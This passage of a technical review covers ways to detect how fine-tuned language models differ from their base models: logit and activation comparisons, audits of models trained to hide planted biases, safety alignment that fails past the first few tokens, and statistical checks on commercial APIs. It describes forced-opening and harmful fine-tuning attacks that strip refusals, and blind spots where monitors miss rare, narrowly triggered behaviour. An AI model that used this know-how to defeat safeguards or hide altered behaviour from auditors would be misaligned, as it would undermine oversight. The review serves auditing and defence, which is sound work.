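The main alternative to Diff Mining compares activations instead of logits. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference between the two models' activations over 10,000 web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into tokens, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever it had learned. An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified at least the broad topic of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models with planted behaviours. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

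These traces faded when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data. With equal amounts of planted and unrelated text, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade given for naming the rough topic. Kocher and colleagues repeated the comparison on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the baking documents, with up to twice as much ordinary text as planted text. At every ratio, Diff Mining listed more relevant tokens than the activation method, and an agent given its list received higher grades.

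This is good evidence that logits can keep a signal that activation averages lose, but it comes from one small model family and one planted topic. The comparison may also make Diff Mining look better than it is. The logit lens and Patchscope are the two common ways to translate activations into tokens. Kocher and colleagues compared against the logit-lens version, although Minder and colleagues had found that Patchscope gave stronger results.

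A more demanding test used a model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released as a practice target for auditors. It is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to believe 52 false claims about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. One claim is that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model was also trained to conceal all this. In an earlier contest with a similar model, not every team of human auditors succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

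A single pass of Diff Mining over web pages produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "Kotlin", a programming language, was on 15% of the lists and "chocolate" on 12.5%. The biases that appeared depended on the text. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which match a bias about answers in Spanish, and maths problems produced "odds", which matches a bias about how to write probabilities.

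"Found" has a weak meaning here, because a token gives the subject of a bias but not its content. The token "Kotlin" does not show that the model acts as if reward models penalise a certain feature of that language. "Math" counts as a match for a bias towards reassuring users that maths can be difficult, though nobody would guess that bias from the word alone. Kocher and colleagues had the list of biases in front of them when they made these matches. They recommend the method as a first pass that suggests where to look, and the result supports little more than that.

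### False leads

An auditor who doesn't know which behaviour was planted also has to decide which tokens to ignore. Of the 52 tokens that Kocher and colleagues list for the biased model on web text, more than a third are digits, placeholders or common words such as "for" and "in". Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only number sequences. Its list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry", but a fragment of program code ranked second.

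When Kocher and colleagues diluted the baking documents with ordinary web text, pornographic words often rose up the list. The researchers suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that training on raw web text brought them back. An auditor can easily skip innocuous tokens, but could easily mistake these words for a sign of planted behaviour. The auditor could check by fine-tuning the base model on ordinary text alone and seeing whether the same words rise, but this requires the weights and a guess about what the ordinary text was.

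Diff Mining also needs a shared tokenizer, which rules out simple comparisons between models from different developers. Limited access to log-probabilities can be a bigger obstacle. If a service returns only the top five, the two models' lists may share no tokens, and the small increases that Diff Mining relies on are mostly outside the top five. Kocher and colleagues think that filling in missing values and repeating prompts might recover part of the signal.

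### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

The most serious objection to all these experiments is that a planted behaviour may be much easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues argue that the traces they found are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring cakes. To test this, they took the part of the tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference between the two models and replaced it with the base model's values. The tuned model's predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary web text, they improved for two of the three models tested, as expected if the bias helped only on the training data.

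Minder and colleagues' method found few or no such traces in models that had received general chat training, and models adapted to a specialist domain were in between. This matters for Diff Mining too, because it counts the same kind of trace, a constant lean towards the training topic. The dilution experiments only partly answer the objection. Planted documents made up a third of the training data even at the strongest dilution, while an unwanted behaviour in a commercial model might come from a tiny fraction of its training data.

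More dilution does not necessarily make the test fairer. In one small Llama model, adding a little unrelated text to the fine-tuning data removed the traces, but the model also learned less of the false information, so a method that finds nothing in such a model may be correct.

Later work complicates the objection, because careless training can also make a behaviour harder to find. According to *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, most models with planted behaviours have much less coherent preferences than their base models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give an example of such damage hindering an audit. Other researchers had trained small Gemma models to follow a hidden rule about whether to buy a car and to answer only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, one of these models gave no reasons, so an auditor had less evidence.

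Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one response over another instead of imitating a single correct response. This restored much of their general ability. The logit lens also tended to become better at revealing the rule in the models that recovered most.

They found a similar pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, in which Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues planted three harmless quirks with up to seven training recipes each. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The sample is small, and the evidence about output probabilities is indirect because the logit lens reads activations. But damage should also be a problem for KL and total variation, because it adds differences unrelated to the planted behaviour.

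The two groups give conflicting advice on how to build better test models. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data arbitrarily, because some models trained on such mixtures wrote worse responses and less natural reasoning. They may disagree partly because Minder and colleagues mixed in raw web text, while Wang and colleagues mixed in conversations.

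Wang and colleagues prefer to average the parameters of the tuned and base models after training, giving the tuned model only enough weight to preserve the behaviour. This should make a harder test for any divergence measure, because it reduces the side effects that now make many models with planted behaviours easy to distinguish from their base models.

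## Observation of trained models: where base and tuned models differ within a response

Planted behaviours may be unrealistically easy to find, so researchers have also examined models that developers trained for ordinary purposes. Safety training is a convenient case because it has a clear main aim, which is to make the tuned model refuse harmful requests that the base model would answer. Researchers can compare the two models' predictions at each position in a response to see where they differ, which an average over positions would hide.

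### The first words of a refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful instructions, then ran the base and chat versions of each model over these answers and computed KL(tuned||base) at every token position. In both families, KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

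To test whether those tokens control refusal, they used the fact that the tuned models nearly always refused in the same words. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues forced the base models, which had no safety training, to begin with similar phrases and then continue freely. A judge model counted the harmful responses:

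| Forced opening | Llama base model | Gemma base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any forced opening, the tuned models gave harmful responses 0% and 2.1% of the time, so a few forced words removed nearly all of the difference between the base and tuned models. In the reverse test, the researchers made the tuned models start with the first tokens of a harmful answer, and the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

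The low KL at later positions is therefore a weakness, because once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as a model without safety training would. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. This raised KL at later positions, and the model often resisted attacks better.

They also fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful questions with answers to remove its safeguards. Here the chat model is the base model, and they computed KL(tuned||base) on the tuned model's own responses. The divergence was again largest at the early tokens. Six training steps raised the share of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%.

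Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, found a similar curve with the same chat model and a copy fine-tuned to answer over 95% of malicious questions. Averaged over 500 samples, KL(base||tuned) was highest at the start of the response and then declined. The two models shared more than half of their 10 most probable tokens, and the overlap grew as the response went on. But the tuned model had lost nearly all of the chat model's refusals, and an auditor who took a top-10 overlap above one half as reassurance would have missed this.

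All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer safety training may reach further into the response.

### Position and token type

KL could be high at the start of a response because of the position itself, or because words such as "Sure" tend to occur there. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They ran a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters over 500 of its own responses to harmful prompts, with and without an added instruction to refuse, so they were comparing two prompts for the same model rather than a base model with a tuned one. At each position they averaged the two directions of KL. This average peaked within the first 10 tokens and had faded after about the 30th.

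They then calculated the mean KL for each type of token and subtracted the mean KL expected from its positions alone. For example, suppose "Sure" always comes first. If the mean KL at the first position is 2 nats over all responses and 5 nats in those that start with "Sure", position accounts for 2 nats and the token itself for the other 3. The ten token types with the highest mean KL included "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", along with formatting such as "Title" and the asterisks that mark bold type. For these, the token itself accounted for more of the KL than its position did.

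This shows that position doesn't fully explain the differences, but not that token type generally matters more, because choosing the ten types with the highest KL also favours types whose KL is well above what their positions would predict.

The formatting tokens on that list are a problem for anyone who hopes that high KL will point to safety. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, measured how big the problem is, also by comparing a model with a copy of itself under an instruction to refuse. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total KL. Within that 8%, they sorted positions into six classes according to the most probable token with and without the instruction:

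- Three classes were safety-critical: turns from compliance towards refusal (such as "The" becoming "But"), moves towards checking for risk ("make" becoming "check"), and explicit words such as "illegal".
- Three were neutral: function words and punctuation, other substitutions with no bearing on safety, and positions where both predictions had the same top token but with different confidence.

The safety-critical classes made up 29.0% of these high-KL tokens and accounted for 48.3% of their KL, so a safety-critical token had about 2.3 times the KL of a neutral one on average. That is a real signal, but 71% of the high-KL positions had nothing to do with refusing, even though the two copies differed only in an instruction to refuse. The relevant share could easily be lower with an ordinary fine-tune, which changes many things at once. The rankings in the experiments with planted behaviours,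 which mostly turned up formatting, are consistent with this.

Liu and colleagues also used the classes in training. They updated models only on the safety-critical tokens, about 2% of the total, and cut the practice responses short where the instructed copy could no longer steer them back to safety. These models were safer and kept more of their reasoning ability than models trained on every token. This supports the classification, although the shorter responses may account for some of the improvement.

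### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

The most detailed study of where a tuned model differs from its base model, *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, March 2026), concerns mathematics. It examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems and earns a reward when software confirms its final answer. The team compared its main base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two tuned versions. One was trained with SimpleRL, which restrains how far the model can change in training, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. The comparison used the tuned models' own solutions to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 32 solutions per problem.

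The team preferred Jensen-Shannon divergence to KL partly because it can handle zero probabilities, which the team considered particularly important in practice. The team generated text with a top-p setting of 0.7, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens that together hold at least 70% of the probability. It computed the divergence after this truncation, so a token could have zero probability under one model but not under the other.

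On the 2024 problems, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The positions that did change had some structure:

- The average divergence was highest at the start of a solution, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual solutions varied a lot, with isolated peaks anywhere.
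- Common function words, reasoning terms and fragments of equations often appeared where the models differed. Numerals and operators mostly appeared where they agreed. But "the" was among the most frequent tokens at divergent positions and still had a low divergence in most of its occurrences, so a list of suspicious words would not have found the changes.
- SimpleRL mainly changed predictions about which the base model was uncertain. DAPO also overturned some confident ones.

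Training on mathematics produces a peak in divergence at the start of the response, as safety training does in the studies above, so early divergence is not specific to safety training. In both cases, the opening tokens probably determine what sort of response follows.

Top-p truncation affects these percentages. If the same token has a probability of at least 0.7 in both models, truncation removes every other token, and the divergence is exactly zero even if that token's probability fell from 0.99 to 0.75. Truncation can also exaggerate a change, as in the savings example, where it raises the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.14 to 0.38. The changes were still sparse when the team repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions. However, the harmful token from the mathematical examples has a divergence of 0.00034 even without truncation, so it would count as "near zero"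 either way. The study shows that most predictions barely changed overall, but a rare token may still have become a thousand times as likely.

Fine-tuning does not always produce sparse change. The team also trained the same base model by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses, on 42,000 examples distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Many more positions diverged than after reinforcement learning, and the divergence stayed higher throughout the response. Part of this gap may come from the data, since DeepSeek-R1's style of reasoning is unfamiliar to the base model, whereas reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. Supervised fine-tuning is still likely to leave an auditor with many more divergent positions to sort through.

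During a smaller Qwen model's DAPO training, the divergence grew steadily, and its 95th and 99th percentiles grew faster than the lower ones. Further training therefore concentrated the change in relatively few positions.

### Mostly the same candidates in a new order

At positions where the Jensen-Shannon divergence exceeded 0.1, the team measured the overlap between the base and tuned models' top-k tokens to see whether tuning had introduced new tokens or reordered ones the base model already ranked highly. The overlap was only about 30% for k = 1. For k = 2 and above, it averaged over 80% for SimpleRL and slightly less for DAPO. The tuned model's top token was among the base model's top three at more than 90% of these positions for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO.

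Reinforcement learning rarely promoted tokens that were very unlikely under the base model. At positions where the models diverged, about 5% of DAPO's top tokens had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Fewer than 17% of DAPO's positions diverged, so these promotions affected fewer than 1 position in 100. The team suggests that they may still matter for the improvement in reasoning, because they were more frequent in the stronger model. After supervised fine-tuning, overlap was lower and such promotions were more common.

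Top-k overlap is informative here because it describes positions that another measure had already selected. On its own, with k of 2 or more, it would miss most of what reinforcement learning changed, because the two models' top-k lists agree closely even where the models differ most.

### Swapping tokens between the models

A large divergence need not matter for the final answer, so the team tested its effect by swapping tokens. The procedure has four steps:

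1. Let one model write a solution, and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models before each token.
2. Where it exceeds a threshold (between 0.03 and 0.1 for these models), draw the next token from the other model.
3. Return to the first model for the following tokens, until the divergence crosses the threshold again.
4. After a fixed number of such draws, let the first model finish alone, and check the answer.

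The table shows how many tokens had to change before the first model's accuracy roughly matched the second's. It leaves out draws in which both models gave the same token. In the first row, only 38 of the 75 draws per solution changed the token.

| Problems | Writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
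| 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| 2024 | Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| 2024 | DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| 2025 | Base | DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| 2025 | DAPO | Base | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

The base model could write more than 90% of the tokens and the mixture would still match the tuned model. On the 2025 problems, the mixture with SimpleRL did slightly better than SimpleRL alone. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token was decisive. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, yet the solutions that followed them differed in quality.

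This result was not guaranteed by construction, even though the mixture follows the tuned model wherever the two models differ by more than the threshold. The team proves that the KL divergence between the mixture and the model that supplies the tokens is at most the threshold times the average number of positions without a swap. With a threshold of 0.03 nats and 1,000 such positions, the bound is 30 nats, which guarantees almost nothing about accuracy. The small differences below the threshold could have added up to the whole improvement, but the experiment shows that they did not.

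Swapping base-model tokens into the tuned model's solutions gives weaker evidence. An unexpected token in the middle of a proof might cause errors regardless of its source, so the fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the tuned model's success depended on its own token choices. Swapping tuned-model tokens into the base model's solutions avoids this problem, because random disruption is unlikely to triple a model's accuracy.

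A further experiment was less conclusive. The team retrained a smaller model, giving extra weight in one version to tokens whose probabilities had just changed a lot, and in another to tokens whose probabilities had changed little. Average accuracy over three sets of problems rose from 42.5% to 45.1% in the first version and to 44.9% in the second. If the tokens that mattered for learning were those with a large KL, the two versions should have had different effects.

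These findings concern mathematics, not safety. The reward applied to every practice problem, so the useful changes appear in almost any solution. A harmful behaviour might appear in only one response in a thousand, so the text examined may contain no position where it is visible. The nearest equivalent for safety is the work of Qi and colleagues on forced openings. It shows that a few tokens can determine whether a response is harmful, but the researchers knew which tokens to try.

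### What a typical average looks like

These results also show that the average divergence can be small even when training greatly improves a model's performance. If 98% of SimpleRL's positions have a divergence of about zero and the other 2% have the maximum of 0.69, the mean is only 0.014. Yet training tripled the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems.

Kishino and colleagues provide reference values for interpreting an average KL. They drew on a collection of 1,018 language models and estimated KL on 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large, general text dataset. For comparison, they added copies of the Pythia models saved at different points in their original training.

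| Models compared | KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| One Pythia model, 1,000 training steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
| Pythia models of one size from different random starting points | about 0.1 |
| Base model and fine-tuned version (66 pairs) | 0.40 (median) |
| Random pairs within one model family | 0.95 (median) |
| Random pairs across families | 2.2 (median) |

A fine-tuned model is thus typically much closer to its base model than to an unrelated model, though further from it than a copy that differs only in its random starting point. This order is more useful than the figures, which rest on the indirect method described earlier. A divergence of 0.40 bits per byte is about 1.1 nats per token, which is more than if every position had the "crypto" shift of 0.83. That is hard to reconcile with the near-zero divergence at most positions after reinforcement learning, even allowing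 for the different models, texts and measures.

An auditor can use the scale to notice that something is badly wrong, such as a supposed fine-tune that is actually a different model, but not to judge whether a fine-tune is safe. Qi and colleagues removed most refusals with only six training steps, and general text contains few of the requests that would reveal this change.

### Effects of the reference text

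Each of these studies chose its text differently, and the choice affects what a low value means. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers that neither model had written. At the first position, only the prompt comes before, so the measure compares how each model would begin its response. A few tokens later, the text is already a compliant answer, and the measure compares how each model would continue something the safe one would almost never have begun. The curve is therefore a good guide to what happens if an attacker forces the opening, but a poor guide to how much the models differ in normal use. Measuring that difference requires text from the models themselves, as in the experiment with 100 harmful examples.

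The figures for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning have a related weakness, because each tuned model was run on its own solutions. The team acknowledges that the solutions generated after supervised fine-tuning may have been unfamiliar to the base model, making it less certain, which could account for some of the difference. Comparing all the models on each set of solutions would separate the effect of the text from that of the training.

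The figures above also do not estimate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between whole responses, because they average the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence over the tuned model's text alone. The team proves that the whole-response divergence splits into a sum over positions, but half of the text must come from each model, and the models must be weighted at each position by how likely each was to have written the preceding tokens. A position adds almost nothing if only one model would plausibly have written those tokens.

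### Effects of the direction and the choice of tokens

For their main safety curves, Qi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both averaged the KL divergence under the safe model, which gave the most weight to the words of a refusal. The safe model was the tuned one for Qi and colleagues, who computed KL(tuned||base), and the base one for Zhao and colleagues, who computed KL(base||tuned). In the experiment with 100 harmful examples, the average was under the unsafe model. The early peak appeared in all three cases, so it does not depend on the direction.

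The height of a peak in per-token divergence depends on the direction of the KL. Suppose a chat model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99.99% of the time, and fine-tuning lowers this to 30%. KL(base||tuned) is then 1.2 nats, and KL(tuned||base) is 5.8. In the earlier example of a lost refusal, KL(base||tuned) was larger because the base model refused only 5% of the time and the other tokens were already common. A good chat model almost always refuses clearly harmful prompts, so the new compliance stands out more than the lost refusals. An auditor looking for lost safeguards should therefore expect KL(tuned||base) to be larger on prompts that the base model reliably refused, and KL(base||tuned) to be larger on borderline prompts that it refused only occasionally.

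The choice of tokens can matter even more than the direction. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* reports KL(tuned||base) for the first token of answers to factual questions. To stop filler words such as "the" from distorting the comparison, the researchers kept only the tuned model's 10 most probable tokens and rescaled both models' probabilities to sum to one. This KL fell as the training data grew from 60 to 240 examples, then rose with more data. It was informative about knowledge, since accuracy on facts that the base model had known well declined as KL rose. But like the renormalised measures discussed earlier, it would be exactly zero for the lost refusal, because "Sorry" is no longer among the tuned model's top 10 tokens.

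## Two-sample tests: experiments and monitoring of deployed models

The studies of trained models needed the weights of both versions. A customer of a commercial service has neither set of weights, and often wants to know only whether the service still runs the same model. The customer can check this with a two-sample test on responses or a few log-probabilities, with a known risk of false alarms.

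### How a two-sample test works

The null hypothesis is that both sets of samples come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, usually 5%. That level is the false-positive rate, the share of identical pairs for which the test would wrongly reject the null hypothesis. Power is the share of different pairs for which the test rejects it. A test with 5% power and a 5% false-positive rate is no better than rejecting the null hypothesis at random for 5% of pairs.

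A permutation test gives a p-value without assumptions about the shape of the distributions. Suppose an evaluator collects four responses to one prompt from each model. The base model's responses are 470, 490, 510 and 530 tokens long and the tuned model's are 60, 65, 75 and 90, so the means differ by 427.5. If the models were identical, the labels "base" and "tuned" would be arbitrary, and all 70 ways of dividing the eight responses into a base group and a tuned group of four each would be equally likely. Only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped give a difference as large as 427.5, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%, and the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that the models are identical.

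With three responses from each model there are only 20 divisions, so the p-value could not fall below 10%, however different the lengths were. Large samples have too many divisions to list, so software tries about 1,000 at random.

The main difficulty in detecting rare behaviour is low statistical power. Suppose the tuned model gives a harmful response 1 time in 1,000 and the base model 1 time in 1,000,000, and the evaluator counts harmful responses. Five from the tuned model and none from the base model would give a p-value of 6%, so the evaluator needs at least six for significance at the 5% level. With 1,000 responses from each model, the chance of seeing at least six is about 0.06%. To reach 80% power, the evaluator would need about 7,900 responses from each model, and would already have to know what to count.

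### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the wording of responses without deciding in advance what to look for. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E k(y, y′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(y, z)

Here y and y′ are independent responses from the base model to the same prompt, z and z′ are responses from the tuned model, and E is the average. The kernel k scores how similar two responses are. If the models are identical, responses are on average as similar across the two models as within each one, and the MMD is zero. The kernel that worked best in the experiments is based on the Hamming distance and counts the positions where two responses have the same token.

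With this kernel, the formula simplifies to a sum of squared differences:

MMD = Σ ( Pₜ(v) − Qₜ(v) )²

The sum is over all positions t and tokens v, where Pₜ(v) and Qₜ(v) are the shares of base and tuned responses with token v at position t. For the single token after "Put your savings in", it comes to 0.29.

Squaring makes this measure very insensitive to rare tokens. The synonym swap from the earlier examples scores 0.08, while the harmful token that rises to 1 in 1,000 scores at most 0.000002. The swap therefore scores at least 40,000 times as high as the harmful token, compared with 200 times as high under total variation.

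The measure also ignores how tokens combine. Suppose the base model writes "buy bonds" half the time and "sell crypto" the other half, and the tuned model does the same with "buy crypto" and "sell bonds". The two models never give the same advice, but both use each word equally often at each position, so the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel cannot separate all distributions. Kernels that can tend to need more data. For example, a kernel that counts only identical responses is useless if a small sample of long responses contains no duplicates.

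### Results for Model Equality Testing

In the main experiments, the models continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, with up to 50 tokens per response. The changes to detect were quantization and watermarking, which biases word choice so that software can later recognise the text. With an average of 10 responses per snippet from each model, the test's median power was 77.4% at a false-positive rate of 5%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

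Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, either on more Wikipedia text or on computer code. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test's power was above 50% in both cases. Training on code had changed how the model continued encyclopedia articles. The test can therefore detect that a model has changed even when the prompts don't resemble the training data, but the difference it detects may have nothing to do with the behaviour the training was meant to produce.

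*Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?* reports tests, run in summer 2024, of 31 commercial endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) that offered Llama models. Serving models at 16-bit precision is common and mostly harmless, so the tests rejected an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version. They still flagged 11 of the 31. One provider's version of the small Llama 3 model differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

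The size of the MMD only moderately predicted differences in quality. On programming problems, it explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two versions. In some pairs with a large MMD, both versions nearly always failed, but in different ways.

### A replication with much lower power

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, repeated the test with 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token responses. For smaller models with 8-bit weights, power was usually close to 0.05 and always below 0.2. The test did better on larger models, but only if the provider used the quantized version for most requests. When the provider used the quantized version for 20% of requests and the original for the rest, power fell to about 0.05.

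The two papers' results are hard to reconcile. Gao and colleagues' figure of 77.4% is a median over several kinds of change, whereas Cai and colleagues tested only 8-bit weights. Cai and colleagues also used permutations, while Gao and colleagues mostly drew extra samples from the reference model, which can give higher power. But Gao and colleagues reported good power against every alternative except 16-bit weights, so these differences probably don't fully explain the disagreement. An evaluator should measure the test's power on a known change of the relevant size before relying on a negative result.

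Cai and colleagues also doubt the positive results. Citing the earlier measurements, they note that the MMD between services running the same model can be large, even for a reputable provider such as Together AI, and they attribute this to differences in inference software. However, Together's endpoints passed all of Gao and colleagues' tests, and their paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. In their own check, Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with greedy decoding, and every service returned at least one response that differed from that of a local copy of the model.

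### Tracking log-probabilities

Log-probabilities contain more information than sampled text, so a test can use far fewer tokens. The test from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, described briefly at the start, has six steps:

1. Send the prompt "x" several times, requesting one output token and the log-probabilities of the most probable candidates. The benchmark experiments used 10 requests.
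2. Do the same with the second service, or with the same service at a later date.
3. List every token that appears in any reply. If a reply lacks one of them, fill the gap with the lowest log-probability in that reply.
4. Average each token's log-probability over the replies in each set.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens.
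6. Pool the replies, divide them at random many times, and repeat steps 4 and 5 each time. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give at least as large a result as the real one.

Averaging over replies reduces the numerical noise between identical requests. The test counts every listed token equally, from the most probable to the twentieth. In this respect it resembles a ranking by log-probability ratio more than KL divergence. However, a harmful token outside the service's short list does not directly affect the result. The test detects fine-tuning because training usually shifts all the model's weights a little, which changes even the reply to "x". Longer prompts improved detection only slightly.

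### Detecting very small changes

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change such tests can detect. It contains 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some versions for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step, and pruned others or added random noise to their weights.

Each method's score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen comparison between an original and an altered model gives a larger test statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's price.

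| Test | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| MMD with the Hamming kernel | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The log-probability test is clearly better than the MMD test. Its lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but it costs over 2,000 times less than they do. MMD's low score is more consistent with Cai and colleagues' results than with the original ones, although many of these changes are smaller than any in the original experiments.

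All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In the smallest model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA. LoRA needed 256 steps to move them as far as one ordinary step did. However, Chauvin and colleagues used the same very low learning rate for both kinds of fine-tuning. Developers usually train LoRA with a much higher rate, so real LoRA fine-tunes may be easier to detect than the benchmark suggests.

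Many services do not return log-probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from output tokens alone. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, such a prompt sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, while most prompts always give the same token. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens disappears from the replies.

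These prompts are easy to find. The researchers sent short random prompts three times each and kept those that gave more than one answer. This produced at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. With five border inputs and three replies to each, the AUC on an extended TinyChange with nine models was 0.90, at a cost of $2.20 a year. The AUC was 0.87 for models fine-tuned by a single step.

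Because of this sensitivity, results on border inputs don't show how large a change is. A tiny change in one logit can raise total variation from 0 to 0.5 on a border input. On an ordinary prompt, the same value would mean that the model had changed its answer half the time.

### Monitoring live services

Chauvin and colleagues ran the log-probability test every hour on 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. A 5% false-positive rate would have produced about 227 false alarms a day, so they instead compared each day's replies with the previous day's. They flagged a change only if the average log-probability had shifted by more than 1.0 and the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

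This rule flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. A shift of 1.0 means the listed probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the rule would probably miss most of the small fine-tunes that the same statistic detects in the laboratory.

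Most of these changes remain unexplained. The researchers asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. Two did not reply, and the other two declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. At one endpoint, the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, which suggests a superficial change in the tokenizer.

Monitoring with border inputs found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. These results had slightly better confirmation, because one change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported that it now sent requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

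### Testing many prompts

When an evaluator tests each prompt separately, the chance of a false rejection grows with the number of prompts. With two identical models and 20 independent prompts, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest fix is to combine all the prompts into one statistic and test it once, as Gao and colleagues do by averaging the MMD over their 25 snippets.

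The alternative is to combine the p-values. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and rejects if the smallest result is below 5%. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values and assumes that the tests are independent. The Cauchy combination test averages tan(π(½ − p)), which is very large when p is close to zero, and works under many kinds of dependence between the tests. The table shows the combined p-values for two invented sets of five prompts.

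| p-values on the five prompts | Bonferroni | Fisher | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.04 on every prompt | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

Fisher's method is best at detecting a weak shift across all the prompts, such as slightly shorter responses. It misses a strong effect on only one prompt, which is the more likely pattern for a harmful behaviour with a narrow trigger. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, chose the Cauchy test for this reason. They ask a model to pick from a short list, such as numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each option. With five such prompts and 50 replies to each, they could reliably tell apart 16 recent models. They estimated the cost of an audit for four of these models, and each came to less than 5 cents.

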